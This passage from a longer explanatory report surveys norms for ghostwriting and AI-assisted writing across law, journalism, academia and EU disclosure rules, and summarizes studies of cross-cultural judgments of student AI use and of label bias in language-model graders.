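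Publishers have added their own requirements. On the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, the research consultant Anwar reports that Elsevier asks authors to name the tool, its purpose and the extent of their oversight, while Taylor & Francis also wants the version number. Anwar calls undisclosed AI drafting a new form of ghost authorship and proposes a three-part scale. Proofreading would generally need no disclosure, generating whole sections would need full disclosure and human checking, and fabricating data would remain forbidden. The middle of the scale is hard to apply because a researcher who uploads ten papers and asks for a literature review may call the result language help, even though the model chose what to include.

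A flat ban on AI drafting would be stricter than many researchers' own views. A reader's comment under Anwar's post summarizes a 2025 survey by the journal Nature of more than 5,000 researchers. About 90% thought it acceptable to edit a paper with AI, and 65% thought it acceptable to have AI write the first draft, though only 8% had done so. Most of those who accepted AI drafts wanted disclosure, but they disagreed about its form.

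### Court papers and judgments

American judges commonly sign opinions that their law clerks, often recent graduates, helped to draft, and the clerks are not named. The opinion is the court's, and its authority comes from the judge's decision to adopt it. An appeals court reviews the reasoning the same way no matter who drafted it.

Lawyers disagree much more about drafting court papers for people who represent themselves, known as pro se litigants. Such a person might pay a lawyer to draft a complaint but not to appear in court. The American Bar Association's ethics committee concluded in *Undisclosed Legal Assistance to Pro Se Litigants* (2007) that the lawyer may draft the complaint without telling the court or making sure that the client does.

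The committee decided that the hidden help has no bearing on the merits of a case, so concealing it is not fraud or dishonesty. The main objection was that courts hold papers from people representing themselves to a lower standard than lawyers' papers, so a litigant with a hidden lawyer might get leniency meant for people without one. The committee replied that a judge will recognize effective legal drafting and see no need for leniency, while ineffective drafting gives the litigant no unfair advantage. It also reasoned that a lawyer who signs nothing has made no statement to the court, and may owe the client confidentiality.

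The opinion replaced the association's own position from 1978, which required litigants to disclose a lawyer's help but not the lawyer's name. It doesn't bind courts, and state rules differ. New York Legal Ethics' *Ethics of Ghost Lawyering* describes a 1987 opinion from the New York City bar that called for the words "Prepared by Counsel" on papers drafted with a lawyer's help. The committee thought that nondisclosure put the other side at a disadvantage and burdened the court with protecting someone who already had help. By 2006 Colorado required the lawyer's name, address, telephone number and registration number. The North Carolina State Bar permits undisclosed drafting unless a law or court order forbids it, partly because lawyers have a duty to help people who can't afford full representation.

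Judges have often been stricter than the association. Slomowitz (2014) wrote that the courts that acknowledge ghostwriting "take a dim view" of it and cite lawyers' duty of candor and the procedural rules on appearing in a case. One federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, has approved it.

The association's argument works best for filings that are clearly good or clearly bad. But a lawyer could draft something plain enough to pass as the client's own work, and the judge might then read it generously. Chatbots weaken the argument further, because anyone can now file fluent prose, so judges can no longer infer from fluency that a lawyer was involved. The underlying disagreement is about what a filing is for. The drafter is irrelevant if the filing only presents the litigant's case, but hiding the drafter is misleading if the court also treats the filing as a sign of how much legal help the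 litigant has.

### Journalism and Europe's disclosure duty

A reporter's byline, too, is testimony that a particular person spoke to the sources and checked the facts. This may explain why Gigot's AI rule is stricter for his staff than for outside contributors. Readers can assess a contributor's argument for themselves, while a staff writer also asks them to trust the newspaper's work.

Part of this is now law in the European Union. Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act covers text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Anyone who uses an AI system professionally to generate or manipulate such text must disclose the use of AI when publishing it. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

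Suppose an AI system drafts an article about a city's budget. If an editor reviews it and the newspaper takes responsibility for it, the newspaper can publish it without a label, even if AI wrote every sentence. A website that posts the same article automatically, without review, has to label it. The Act's wording sets no minimum for how closely the editor must read. For text, the rule depends less on who wrote it than on whether someone takes responsibility for it, so a ghostwritten column in an edited newspaper easily complies.

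The disclosure duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, took effect six days earlier, and news of a delay caused some confusion. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* (2026) explains that the Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me?* confirms that it left the disclosure duty in Article 50(4) on its original timetable. Publishers don't have to label content generated before August 2. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

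Companies that provide AI systems have a separate duty to mark synthetic output in a form that software can read. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives December 2, 2026 as the deadline for systems already on the market in August, so the duty now covers both older and newer systems.

These marks don't match the labels that readers see. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, reports that text from Anthropic's Claude carries a watermark that software can detect, even when the model only proofread the text, which the Act exempts. A person who used Claude to correct the commas in their own essay could therefore have a marked text, while a newspaper can run a fully AI-written article with no visible label. Teachers or editors would be wrong to treat a watermark as proof of ghostwriting.

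### Assessed student work

Under the *Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022*, selling contract cheating services has been a crime in England since June 28, 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. According to FE News' *Turnitin welcomes UK Government essay mill ban*, Australia, Ireland and New Zealand already had similar laws.

The offense covers anyone who, in the course of business, completes all or part of an assignment that the student must complete personally, or arranges for someone else to do it. Supplying material prepared for the assignment also counts, unless the material is generally available for free or appears in a published textbook or study guide. The penalty is a fine. Advertising the service is a separate offense. A student doesn't commit the offense merely by using the service, although the university can still punish them.

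Parliament made contract cheating a crime but left teachers to decide how much help is allowed. The Act defines "personally" to include any help that the assignment permits. If a lecturer allows proofreading, a paid proofreader is within the law, but selling the same work may become illegal if the lecturer changes the instructions next year.

The government said it banned essay mills because of the sellers' conduct as well as the grades. Education Hub's *Essay mills are now illegal* (2022) said that many of these companies market themselves as legitimate academic support, and cited reports that some blackmail their customers.

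The Act does not mention AI. A company that sells access to a chatbot acts in the course of business, and its model can produce material for an assignment, but a court would have to decide whether that amounts to the offense. Much could depend on the defense for providers who did not know, and could not with reasonable diligence have known, that the student might use the material or had to do the work personally. A request that includes the assignment sheet, the grading criteria and the deadline is much stronger evidence of this than a bare request for 800 words about failure. A standard contract term stating that students won't submit the material is not enough by itself to establish the defense.

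### Where purpose settles the matter and where it doesn't

Most of these rules follow from what readers would lose if they learned that someone else wrote the text. If the signer speaks for an office, readers lose little, so the signer's approval is enough. If the signer is giving testimony, readers need someone who can answer for the content, and they need to know about any helper whose role affects how much they should trust it. If the text is supposed to show what the signer can do, readers lose the evidence they asked for, and the assessor decides which help is harmless.

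No profession's code sets out this scheme, and some rules don't fit it. The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times publish opinion columns for the same purpose but have opposite AI rules for outside contributors. The ghostwriters' warning about unrevised text is based on copyright, which has nothing to do with what readers rely on. Purpose is a good basis for a first guess at a norm, but a model that used purpose alone would get some newspapers' rules wrong.

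Job applications inform employers about applicants and can also test their ability. The facts in a résumé have to be true, but few employers care whether a friend or a paid résumé writer arranged them. The same goes for most cover letters, but a copywriting applicant's letter is also a work sample, so having it ghostwritten means submitting someone else's work. A take-home writing test is more clearly a test of ability, whatever the job. A model can therefore infer more about the norm from the job advertisement than from the words "cover letter".

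Admissions essays are harder because universities read them both as applicants' accounts of their own lives and as a way to compare applicants, often partly on how they think and write. A ghostwriter could put an applicant's true memories into better prose, as in a memoir, but the UCAS and Notre Dame rules against AI drafting mostly protect the comparison. A model that followed the memoir's norm would break these rules even if it invented nothing, because that norm would allow the whole essay to be ghostwritten as long as the story was true.

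Whether a minister may preach someone else's sermon can depend on the congregation. In 1547 the Church of England issued a book of homilies for clergy to read aloud. A priest who read one was speaking for the church, and congregations had no reason to expect original work. The same homily might make a congregation feel cheated if it expects personal testimony from a minister who has spent the week working through a passage. A trial sermon, preached by a minister applying for a post, is also a demonstration of ability. An AI model asked for "a sermon on forgiveness" cannot tell from those words alone which of these expectations apply.

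### When the rules change

The rules for writing a text can change even when its purpose stays the same, because a new tool can let people write something without understanding it. STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, has rewritten its rules for 2027 for this reason. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that people can now use AI to make progress on important open problems, or solve them, without understanding the problem or the field. The committee did not want speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own papers.

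One publication venue decided to allow AI use. Authors must disclose substantive use in the paper, but not minor copy-editing of their own text. All listed authors must be human and take full responsibility. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, partly because authors should be willing to stand behind their work. No one may be listed as an author on more than five submissions.

Each submission also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the problem, the results and the main ideas of the proof. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* lets authors use AI to prepare the slides and edit the recording, but an author has to give the talk. The conference keeps the videos private and doesn't grade production quality. Reviewers don't have to watch them, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

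Medical writers know an older version of this test. AMWA's guide quotes advice that people who couldn't give a talk about a project and answer questions on it shouldn't be among its authors. For most of the history of science, writing the paper was decent evidence that its authors could do both. STOC no longer assumes this and asks for a video. That is an imperfect check, because an author can rehearse a script that a model wrote, and nobody can ask questions during a recording. Submissions also rose despite the new requirements. The previous two conferences received about 800 each, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. STOC's public list shows 1,665, although there might have been more without the limit.

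FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, is also changing its rules. For 2026, it prohibited AI-generated text in papers and allowed only disclosed help with formatting, grammar and fluency. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) announced that authors may now use AI to create content if they disclose it and remain fully responsible. A model that learned the 2026 rule would refuse help that the 2027 rule allows.

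Some researchers are pushing the other way by signing the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, a pledge to decline to review papers whose prose seems to be mostly AI-generated. They argue that reviewers normally assume the authors chose each claim deliberately and can defend it, and that heavily generated prose gives reviewers less reason to assume this. They concede that AI prose is an imperfect sign of how involved the authors were, and they want publishers to find stronger assurances. STOC's video is one attempt to provide them. But a paper can satisfy a conference's written rule and still lose reviewers because of how it reads, so a researcher who asks a model to draft a paper needs to know about both the rule and the pledge.

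### The rules by field

| Field | Rule or custom | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political speeches and corporate statements | Others may write them without disclosure; the speaker or signer approves | The text commits an office |
| Judges' opinions | Clerks may help draft them; the judge adopts and signs them | The text speaks for the court |
| Memoirs and business books | The ghostwriter may stay unnamed; Gotham's guidelines ask writers to tell clients and publishers about AI | Readers rely on the subject's memories and views; publishers need copyright and accurate facts |
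| Medical papers | Authors meet all four ICMJE criteria; the paper acknowledges writing help, including AI | Doctors need to know who judged the data and who answers for it |
| STOC 2027 papers | AI may help write; authors disclose substantive use and explain the work on video | Authors should understand what they present |
| Papers for litigants without a lawyer | The American Bar Association requires no disclosure; some courts and states do | Lawyers disagree about whether hidden help wins undeserved leniency |
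| Newspaper opinion columns | Custom allows ghostwriters; newspapers differ on AI | Readers want the contributor's own argument |
| Text on public matters in the EU | Publishers label AI text unless it has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility | Somebody should answer for what the public reads |
| Assessed student work | Students may use only permitted help; selling the work is a crime in England | The text is evidence of ability |
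| Admissions essays | UCAS and Notre Dame allow brainstorming and checking, but not AI drafting | The essay tells the applicant's story and helps compare applicants |
| Job applications | The facts must be true; help with wording is usually fine unless writing is part of the job | Employers rely on the facts, and sometimes on the prose |
| Sermons | Varies by church and congregation | The preacher may speak for the church or from personal study |

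## How judgments differ between countries and educational traditions

Students under the same course rules can disagree about whether a classmate broke them, and Harrington, Zlotnikova and colleagues (2025), in *Did Alice Do Wrong?*, found this kind of disagreement between a Canadian and a South Korean university. In the fall of 2024 they surveyed 262 students at the University of Toronto Scarborough and 48 at Sungkyunkwan University. Each student read eight vignettes in which Alice, a student in an introductory programming course, uses an AI tool on an assignment. After each vignette, students rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), one that Alice acted unethically and the other that her actions would break the rules at their own institution.

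The Canadian students' ratings for "unethical" averaged 2.60 and the Korean students' 1.78. For "against the rules", the averages were 2.81 and 1.80. The gap over the rules is more surprising, because the rules were nearly the same. Neither university had a clear campus-wide mandate on AI, both left the decision to instructors, and the surveyed courses had identical policies. The paper doesn't report what those policies allowed, so readers can't tell which group judged the rules more accurately. Students who thought Alice had acted unethically also tended to think she had broken the rules, with a correlation above 0.8. Many of them may have guessed the rule from their own ethical judgment.

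### What Alice copied

The vignettes vary how much AI-generated code ends up in the assignment, how much understanding Alice shows, and whether she uses the tool early, midway or late in her work. The Canadian students were stricter in every case, and the table gives the size of the gap between the two universities for each vignette. Zero would mean that the two groups answered alike, and researchers usually call 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

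| What Alice does | AI code in the assignment | Gap on "unethical" | Gap on "against the rules" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a full AI solution, then writes her own | Low | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Copies a full AI solution, then deletes and rewrites each function | Low | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Reads an AI version of one function, then writes her own | Low | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Reads an AI correction of her function, then fixes her own code | Low | 0.22 | 0.25 |
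| Has the AI pick the working solution from several she found online, then tries to reproduce it herself | Low | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Pastes in an AI correction of her function | Medium | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Copies five lines of AI code and edits them | High | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Has the AI pick the working solution from several she found online, then copies it | High | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The two groups agreed most when Alice read the AI's full solution and copied nothing. Their "unethical" ratings for that vignette did not differ significantly once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The groups generally differed most when she pasted code in.

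The amount of AI code also influenced the ratings most overall. For "unethical", it accounted for more than five times as much variation as the stage at which Alice used the tool, and more than ten times as much as her understanding.

Amount plausibly mattered most, but the weights for understanding and stage depend on some doubtful labels. In two vignettes Alice reads the AI's code "to get a sense of how it works", closes the window and writes her own, yet the researchers labeled her understanding low in one and high in the other. Two vignettes begin identically, with Alice stuck on one function, but the researchers labeled them as different stages. They also labeled her understanding high when she pastes a corrected function straight into her work, although the study's codebook counts copying and pasting with superficial changes as low. The study therefore can't show how much students care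 about understanding.

### Other explanations for the gap

All four averages are below 3, the midpoint of the scale, so on balance neither group thought that Alice had done wrong, though the Canadian students were less sure.

An average near the middle can also come from students who marked "neither disagree nor agree" because they had no opinion or didn't know the rule. Canadian students chose this answer more often than Korean students on two general questions, whether AI was harming academic integrity and whether it was harming learning. But the two groups' overall answers to those questions barely differed, so Korean students don't seem to mark lower numbers on every question. Harrington and colleagues warn that response styles may still explain part of the gap.

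The Canadian students were taking introductory programming as an elective, much like Alice, while the Korean students were taking courses in databases, language processing and the ethics of data. Most of the Canadians were in their first two years of study, and most of the Koreans were in their third or fourth. The researchers found no effect of year, but the two groups overlapped so little in year that the test could hardly separate year from country.

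The level of the course may matter. Prather, Denny and colleagues (2023), in *The Robots are Here*, surveyed computing instructors and students in several countries. Many instructors thought students shouldn't use AI while learning the basics but could use it in advanced courses, and some students agreed. A fourth-year student used to advanced courses might be relaxed about Alice in any country.

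The study also included only one university from each country, so its results could reflect a difference between two campuses rather than between countries. It covers only code, which students might judge differently from essays because programmers routinely reuse working functions and people don't usually read programs for the author's voice. Students might also judge the two alike, since both are graded as evidence of ability, but the survey didn't ask about essays.

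### A cultural theory that fits either result

Harrington and colleagues explain the gap with Geert Hofstede's theory, which compares national cultures on dimensions such as individualism and power distance (how far people accept unequal authority). On this account, Canadians value originality and personal responsibility, while Koreans are more likely to treat knowledge as shared and helping as a virtue.

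A third dimension, uncertainty avoidance, predicts the opposite. It measures how threatened people feel by ambiguity, and the paper's literature review cites South Korea as a country where it is high. According to the review, people in such countries tend to see AI tools as risky and potentially dishonest, and prefer strict rules. Korean students should therefore have judged Alice more harshly than Canadian students did. The paper's conclusion nevertheless names uncertainty avoidance among the factors that shape students' reasoning.

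Power distance can also explain opposite behaviors. The review suggests that students who defer to teachers may assume they can use AI if nobody has forbidden it, but they could just as easily avoid AI until a teacher allows it. Even individualism doesn't consistently predict attitudes to AI. The review describes a study in which students in Serbia, which it calls collectivist, were cautious about AI, while students in individualist Austria embraced it. That is roughly the reverse of the pattern in Korea and Canada.

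With several dimensions to choose from, researchers can explain almost any difference between two countries after seeing it. A fair test would need predictions made in advance and many more countries.

Harrington and colleagues also cite Prather and colleagues for a link between a country's uncertainty avoidance and seeing AI use as misconduct. Prather and colleagues surveyed 57 instructors from 12 countries and 171 students from 17, but they compared students with instructors, not countries with each other. Harrington and colleagues say elsewhere in their paper that the study does not specifically examine cross-cultural perceptions. The sample was also poorly suited to comparing countries, because more than four fifths of the students came from New Zealand, Jordan, the United States, Indonesia and Australia, leaving about 29 from the other 12 countries.

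### The dispute over culture and plagiarism

The idea that some cultures treat knowledge as shared comes from an older debate about why students from China and elsewhere in Asia copy from sources when they write in English. Pennycook (1996), in *Borrowing Others' Words*, argued that plagiarism is not black and white, that teachers cannot prevent it with threats and warnings, and that understanding it requires looking at how text, memory and learning are related. Hu and Sun (2016), in *Chinese University EFL Teachers’ Knowledge of and Stance on Plagiarism*, list this article and one by Sowden (2005) among works suggesting that cultures differ in how they understand and accept plagiarism. Supporters of this view often point to schools in Confucian-influenced societies, where students memorize and imitate model texts. A student taught this way might think a borrowed passage shows learning, even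 though a British lecturer would consider it plagiarism.

Interviews and questionnaires with overseas students on two postgraduate management programs gave this view some support. *Cultural values, plagiarism, and fairness* concluded that plagiarism often has many complex causes shaped by culture, and that teachers need to understand students' assumptions to treat students ethically.

Dilin Liu, who went to school in China, objected in 2005 that no teacher there had told him copying was acceptable and many had warned against it. McCormack (2006), in *China: 1000 year history against plagiarism*, quotes Liu's account of the Chinese word *piaoqie*, which means robbing and stealing someone else's writing. Liu Zongyuan and Han Yu, famous writers of the Tang dynasty, used it to condemn plagiarists about 1,200 years ago.

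Later research found similar condemnation in more recent periods. *Chinese attitudes to plagiarism* (Li and Flowerdew, 2023) analyzes Chinese editors' statements on plagiarism cases from the 1950s and 1960s as evidence against the view that Confucian-influenced cultures accept plagiarism. The reasons for condemning plagiarism changed with the politics of the time. Li's *Perspectives on the Issue of Plagiarism in China* describes critics from the 1950s to the 1970s who praised labor and denounced plagiarism as part of a "bourgeois exploitative ideology". A Western editor would probably have condemned the same articles for different reasons.

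This history disproves the claim that China lacked a concept of plagiarism. It is weaker evidence about ordinary students, since famous writers and editors may condemn a practice because it is common.

The way students are taught to write could explain why some from a country that condemns plagiarism still commit it. In *Education on Plagiarism*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined 60 Chinese-language textbooks on academic writing. The books defined plagiarism much as English-language guides do but concentrated on large-scale copying. They told students to be disciplined and to acknowledge sources in the right format, but hardly taught them how to use a source within a sentence or paragraph. The researchers also looked at 12 English-language books, many of which show an original passage beside acceptable and unacceptable versions of it.

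Chinese universities may reinforce this emphasis. They commonly check theses with software that measures how much of the text matches other sources, and typically allow no more than 15% to 30%. A student could conclude that one copied paragraph is fine as long as the total stays under the limit. According to Li, Chinese authorities treated copying on this scale as "citation negligence" until May 2019, when an official document defined it as "textual plagiarism".

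Hu and Sun tested what Chinese teachers recognize as plagiarism. They gave 108 English teachers from 38 universities a short paragraph and six rewritten versions. Four versions were too close to the original and two were acceptable, according to a standard that four American professors had confirmed. About 95% of the teachers identified each of the two closest versions as plagiarism, but only 59% identified the plagiarized version that changed the original most. When teachers thought a version was plagiarized, they graded it harshly, giving it an average of 1.73 points out of 10.

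The teachers were strict about plagiarism but disagreed about where paraphrase ends and plagiarism begins. The study included no teachers from other countries, so it can't show whether these teachers disagreed more than British or American teachers would. Teachers of English are also more likely than most of their colleagues to know Anglo-American rules.

Nearly half of the teachers had studied abroad where Anglo-American rules are standard, but they were no better at identifying the plagiarized versions than those who hadn't, which doesn't fit the training explanation well. Perhaps teachers who stayed in China had learned the same rules there, or studying abroad doesn't teach people to tell paraphrase from plagiarism.

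Language is another possible cause. To paraphrase well, a writer needs several ways of saying the same thing, and students writing in a second language may stay close to the source because they know only one. According to Harrington and colleagues' summary, *Cross-Cultural Differences in Plagiarism* (Simon, 2019) attributes much misconduct to language barriers, poor training in academic writing and weak institutional support, and warns against generalizing about cultures. LoCastro and Masuko (2002), in *Plagiarism and Academic Writing of Learners of English*, considered three possible reasons for plagiarism among students in Japan: a wish to cut corners, different cultural practices, and a lack of skill or fluency.

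Teachers' training may affect how they explain students' plagiarism. *Chinese college English teachers perceptions of plagiarism among Chinese college EFL learners* compared 29 teachers who had trained in English-medium programs with 30 who had not. The first group tended to see plagiarism as a cultural or educational problem, and the second as a language problem. The groups were small, but some of the teachers trained in English-medium programs may have learned the cultural explanation along with the Anglo-American rules.

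The two sides also partly disagree about what counts as culture. Textbooks that skip paraphrasing, for example, are both a gap in training and part of an educational tradition. Bloch (2007) takes a middle position in *Plagiarism Across Cultures*. He argues that Chinese and Western views differ in critical ways, but that the relationship between them is often more complex than people think.

The explanations make different predictions. If students lack training, practice with real examples should change how they write, but if they have different values, they might learn the rule and still not see why it matters. *Plagiarism and English for academic purposes* lists the causes of plagiarism among the questions that remain unanswered after some 35 years of research, and finds little solid evidence about which teaching methods work.

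The debate is about students who copy from a source without credit, so even settling it would tell us little about how people judge ghostwriting. A student who sees classic texts as common property may still think it wrong to pay someone to write an essay. The Korean students' leniency toward Alice is therefore weak evidence of how they would judge a student who had a chatbot write an essay.

### Outside the university

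Public letter-writers made ghostwriting an ordinary street trade in places where many people could not write. They have worked in Mexico City's Plaza de Santo Domingo and outside post offices in Indian cities, writing petitions, love letters and news for relatives. Families who received these letters often knew the sender couldn't have written them, but still took the message as the sender's. Paris had public letter-writers too, so the custom had more to do with literacy than with any one culture.

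This seems to conflict with how harshly Nakano's Japanese readers judged AI help with personal messages. But those readers could assume that the sender was able to write a thank-you letter unaided. The letter-writers' customers had to get help, so doing so didn't suggest that they cared less.

A well-known scandal broke in Japan in 2014 when Takashi Niigaki revealed that he had composed music for the celebrated composer Mamoru Samuragochi for 18 years. The press called Niigaki a ghostwriter. Samuragochi had also presented himself as completely deaf, which Niigaki disputed, so the anger wasn't only about authorship.

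Under China's Academic Degrees Law, in force since January 2025, a ghostwritten thesis is grounds for refusing or revoking a degree, as are plagiarism and fabrication. England also treats a ghostwritten thesis as illegitimate, but its law on contract cheating targets the seller rather than the student's degree.

### Disagreement within one place

People surveyed in a single place also disagree widely. Chan (2023), in *Is AI Changing the Rules of Academic Misconduct?*, asked 393 students at universities in Hong Kong to rate various practices on a five-point scale. They mostly agreed that having a ghostwriter write an assignment is plagiarism (an average of 3.99), almost as strongly as they did for copying a source word for word (4.13). Unacknowledged collaboration between students averaged 3.79. The Hong Kong students were mostly less forgiving than students in Bahrain, which Harrington and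 colleagues' review describes as collectivist. The review cites research in which students there saw some cheating as a way of helping others.

Chan asked whether each use of AI was academic misconduct. Submitting a chatbot's answer unchanged received an average rating of 3.44, even though the student in the vignette acknowledged the tool. The average fell to 2.75 if the student also checked the facts, edited the text and added references, and to 2.09 if AI only checked the grammar.

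Students gave an assignment written without AI or the internet an average rating of 2.01, although the lowest possible rating was 1. Some must have misread the question or answered carelessly, so an average near 2 in this survey means almost no objection. The difference between 3.99 for a ghostwriter and 3.44 for a chatbot is also hard to interpret, because the question changed from plagiarism to misconduct and only the chatbot's help was acknowledged.

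The standard deviation was above 1 for every item and about 1.27 for the ghostwriter item, which averaged 3.99. With that much spread, some students must have disagreed that using a ghostwriter is plagiarism, though they may still have thought it was wrong. *University students' and staff's perceptions of third-party writing assistance and plagiarism* (Möller, 2023) found that New Zealand students didn't always regard unacceptable help as plagiarism, which they associated with copied text.

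Möller interviewed undergraduates and surveyed teaching staff about scenarios involving collaboration, editing, reused text and ghostwriting. All the students and most of the staff rejected cases where a student avoided the work of writing, for example by getting the assignment from someone else. Both groups accepted collaboration when the discussion explained something to the student. They were much less certain about editing, reused text and software that suggests phrasing. The teachers Hu and Sun studied in China also agreed about blatant cases and disagreed about borderline ones, although they were judging copying from sources.

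Instructors in the survey by Prather and colleagues were divided too. They agreed that it is unethical for a student to generate a whole assignment without understanding the code, but split about evenly on whether it is ethical when the student fully understands it. Of the 171 students, 29 wanted to ban AI from all coursework and exams, a smaller number would always allow it, and most thought it depended on the circumstances.

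In the Alice study, students' average "unethical" ratings differed by 0.82 between the two universities. This is a big gap for a survey of opinions, about 1.3 times the standard deviation within each university, which the published analysis implies was about 0.62. Still, the difference between the universities accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in students' ratings, or about 30% if the two groups had been equal in size. Nearly all the rest is disagreement among students at the same university.

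A model that guessed a student's opinion of Alice from their country would do somewhat better than chance, but it would often be wrong. It would do worse if it treated that opinion as the course's rule, because the surveyed courses in the two countries had the same policy. A request in Korean may also come from a student in Toronto. Since both universities left the decision to instructors, the model would learn more from a line in the course syllabus than from the student's nationality.

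## How models judge who wrote a text and whether that matters

Teachers, editors and journals increasingly use models to read texts as well as write them. A model that reads a text may work out who wrote it, and may rate the text differently as a result. It may also have to decide whether the writer was allowed to get help. Researchers have tested how well models identify writers and how authorship labels change their ratings. But there appears to be no published experiment in which models judge vignettes about ghostwriting, like the ones about Alice that students judged. The closest evidence comes from research on moral judgment in general, in which models judged bribes, lies and divorce.

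### The same passages with the labels swapped

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one dull anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 different styles. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version of the story in the same styles. They asked 556 people and 13 models whether Queneau's or GPT-4's passage better matched each style. Some judges saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's passage appeared to be Queneau's.

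| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's passage | Models that chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points toward the passage labeled as human, and models' choices by 34.3 points. These figures combine two changes, because the swap gives GPT-4's passage the human label and takes it away from Queneau's. Compared with no labels, correct labels reduced the choice of GPT-4's passage by about 7 points among people and 20 among models. All 13 models were more biased than people were on average.

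The researchers repeated the test on the models, first with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and then with a label that credited an award-winning AI. The models' bias was about as large each time, so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it.

One exercise banned the letter "e", a rule anyone can check, and GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. Models chose this attempt 29% of the time when the labels were correct, but 64% of the time when it was labeled as written by a human. People chose it less often under the false label, 18% of the time compared with 39%, although only about 30 people judged it under each label.

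In a second study, 14 models compared one another's passages with Queneau's. The bias was 25.8 points, and in about a third of 5,846 paired comparisons, the same model changed its choice when the labels changed. The reasons changed too, as when Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented science-fiction vocabulary under the correct labels but dismissed the same words as excessive when the labels were swapped. A teacher who asks a model to justify a grade could therefore get a plausible explanation that depends on the label.

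Haverals and Martin suggest that models learn this bias from text that mentions AI alongside criticism, and from training that rewards them for deferring to people, but they didn't test either explanation. The models they studied date from 2025 or earlier. The task also exaggerates small preferences, because even a slight one is enough to decide between two passages of similar quality.

### Disclosure notices and file names

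The bias looks much smaller when judges score one text at a time. In *Penalizing Transparency?*, Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025) showed 1,970 people a human-written health news article. They varied the author's apparent race and gender, and whether a notice said AI tools had assisted. They also collected 2,520 ratings of the article from two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. The notice lowered both people's and models' ratings, but by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale.

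The author's identity also affected the models' ratings, but it had no detectable effect on people's. Without the notice, GPT-4o-mini rated the article 0.14 points higher when the author appeared to be Black than when the author appeared to be Asian, and Qwen rated it 0.13 points higher for a woman than for a man. These preferences largely disappeared when the notice was present. Disclosure therefore lowered ratings most for the groups that each model had favored.

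Cheong and colleagues think the models' training may have overcorrected in favor of marginalized groups, and that this correction is fragile. But the preferences might also reflect the authors' expertise. To make the authors' identities noticeable, the researchers gave some of them related expertise, such as inclusive health care in Black communities, which could be a good reason to favor them on a health story. With only one article and two small models, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

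The most recent test used current models and a subtler cue, the file name. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. Popov had written all four without AI. The file name either gave no author or named Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as the source. Each model scored each combination of document and file name 152 times.

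Compared with no name or "Sergey", an AI's name lowered the average score GPT gave by 0.09 points and Gemini's by 0.20, but raised Claude's by 0.12. The effects were larger on some single documents. Claude's average score for a book extract varied by up to 0.85 points depending on the file name, which is 44% of the gap between its scores for the best and worst documents. Gemini's average scores for Chen and Sergey were nearly the same, but it scored Chen 0.24 points higher on an exam answer and 0.35 points lower on the book extract.

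Popov then repeated the test on 90 texts that the three companies' models had written. This time all three judges scored files with an AI's name 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than files with a person's name.

Current models may be less biased than the ones that judged Queneau, but the two tasks are too different to show this. A label's effect also depends on how the model receives the file. When Popov had to paste the file names into the prompt, the label "Claude" raised the score Claude gave the exam answer from 3.56 to 4.25. When Claude opened an uploaded file, the same label lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49.

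All these experiments concern authorship, but they measure how good a text seems, not whether the help was acceptable.

### A rule that nobody chose

When an institution acts on a model's scores, the distinction between quality and acceptability disappears. Texas already uses automated systems to grade written answers in its state school tests, and in 2026 leading economics journals began using an AI tool, Refine.ink, to check papers before publication. These systems do not necessarily have the biases described above. The risk arises when a model's input includes a declaration, an acknowledgment or a file name along with the text it is scoring.

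Suppose that a scholarship committee allows applicants to use AI if they disclose it, and has a model score the essays. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point, and the cutoff lets through 10% of the applicants who disclose nothing. If disclosure lowers a score by 0.2 points, as an AI's name did on average with Gemini, only about 4.6% of equally good applicants who disclose will get through. Applicants who follow the committee's rule and disclose their AI use would then have about half the chance of a scholarship that they would have if they hid it.

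No one on the committee chose that rule, and it could change without anyone noticing. If the committee switched to a model that responded as Claude did to Popov's own documents, disclosure would become a small advantage. A committee that looked only at average scores might miss the problem either way, because a fifth of a point looks harmless even though it can change results near a cutoff.

Popov suggests removing identifying information from files and averaging scores from several models. Averaging works only if the models' biases differ. On the four human-written documents, the three models' average penalty for an AI's name would be about 0.06 points, because Claude's bias partly cancels the other two. On the AI-written texts, all three penalize the AI's name, so the average penalty would be about 0.12. A more direct solution is to keep the disclosure from the grader and have someone else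 check whether the help was allowed.

### Models that don't need a label

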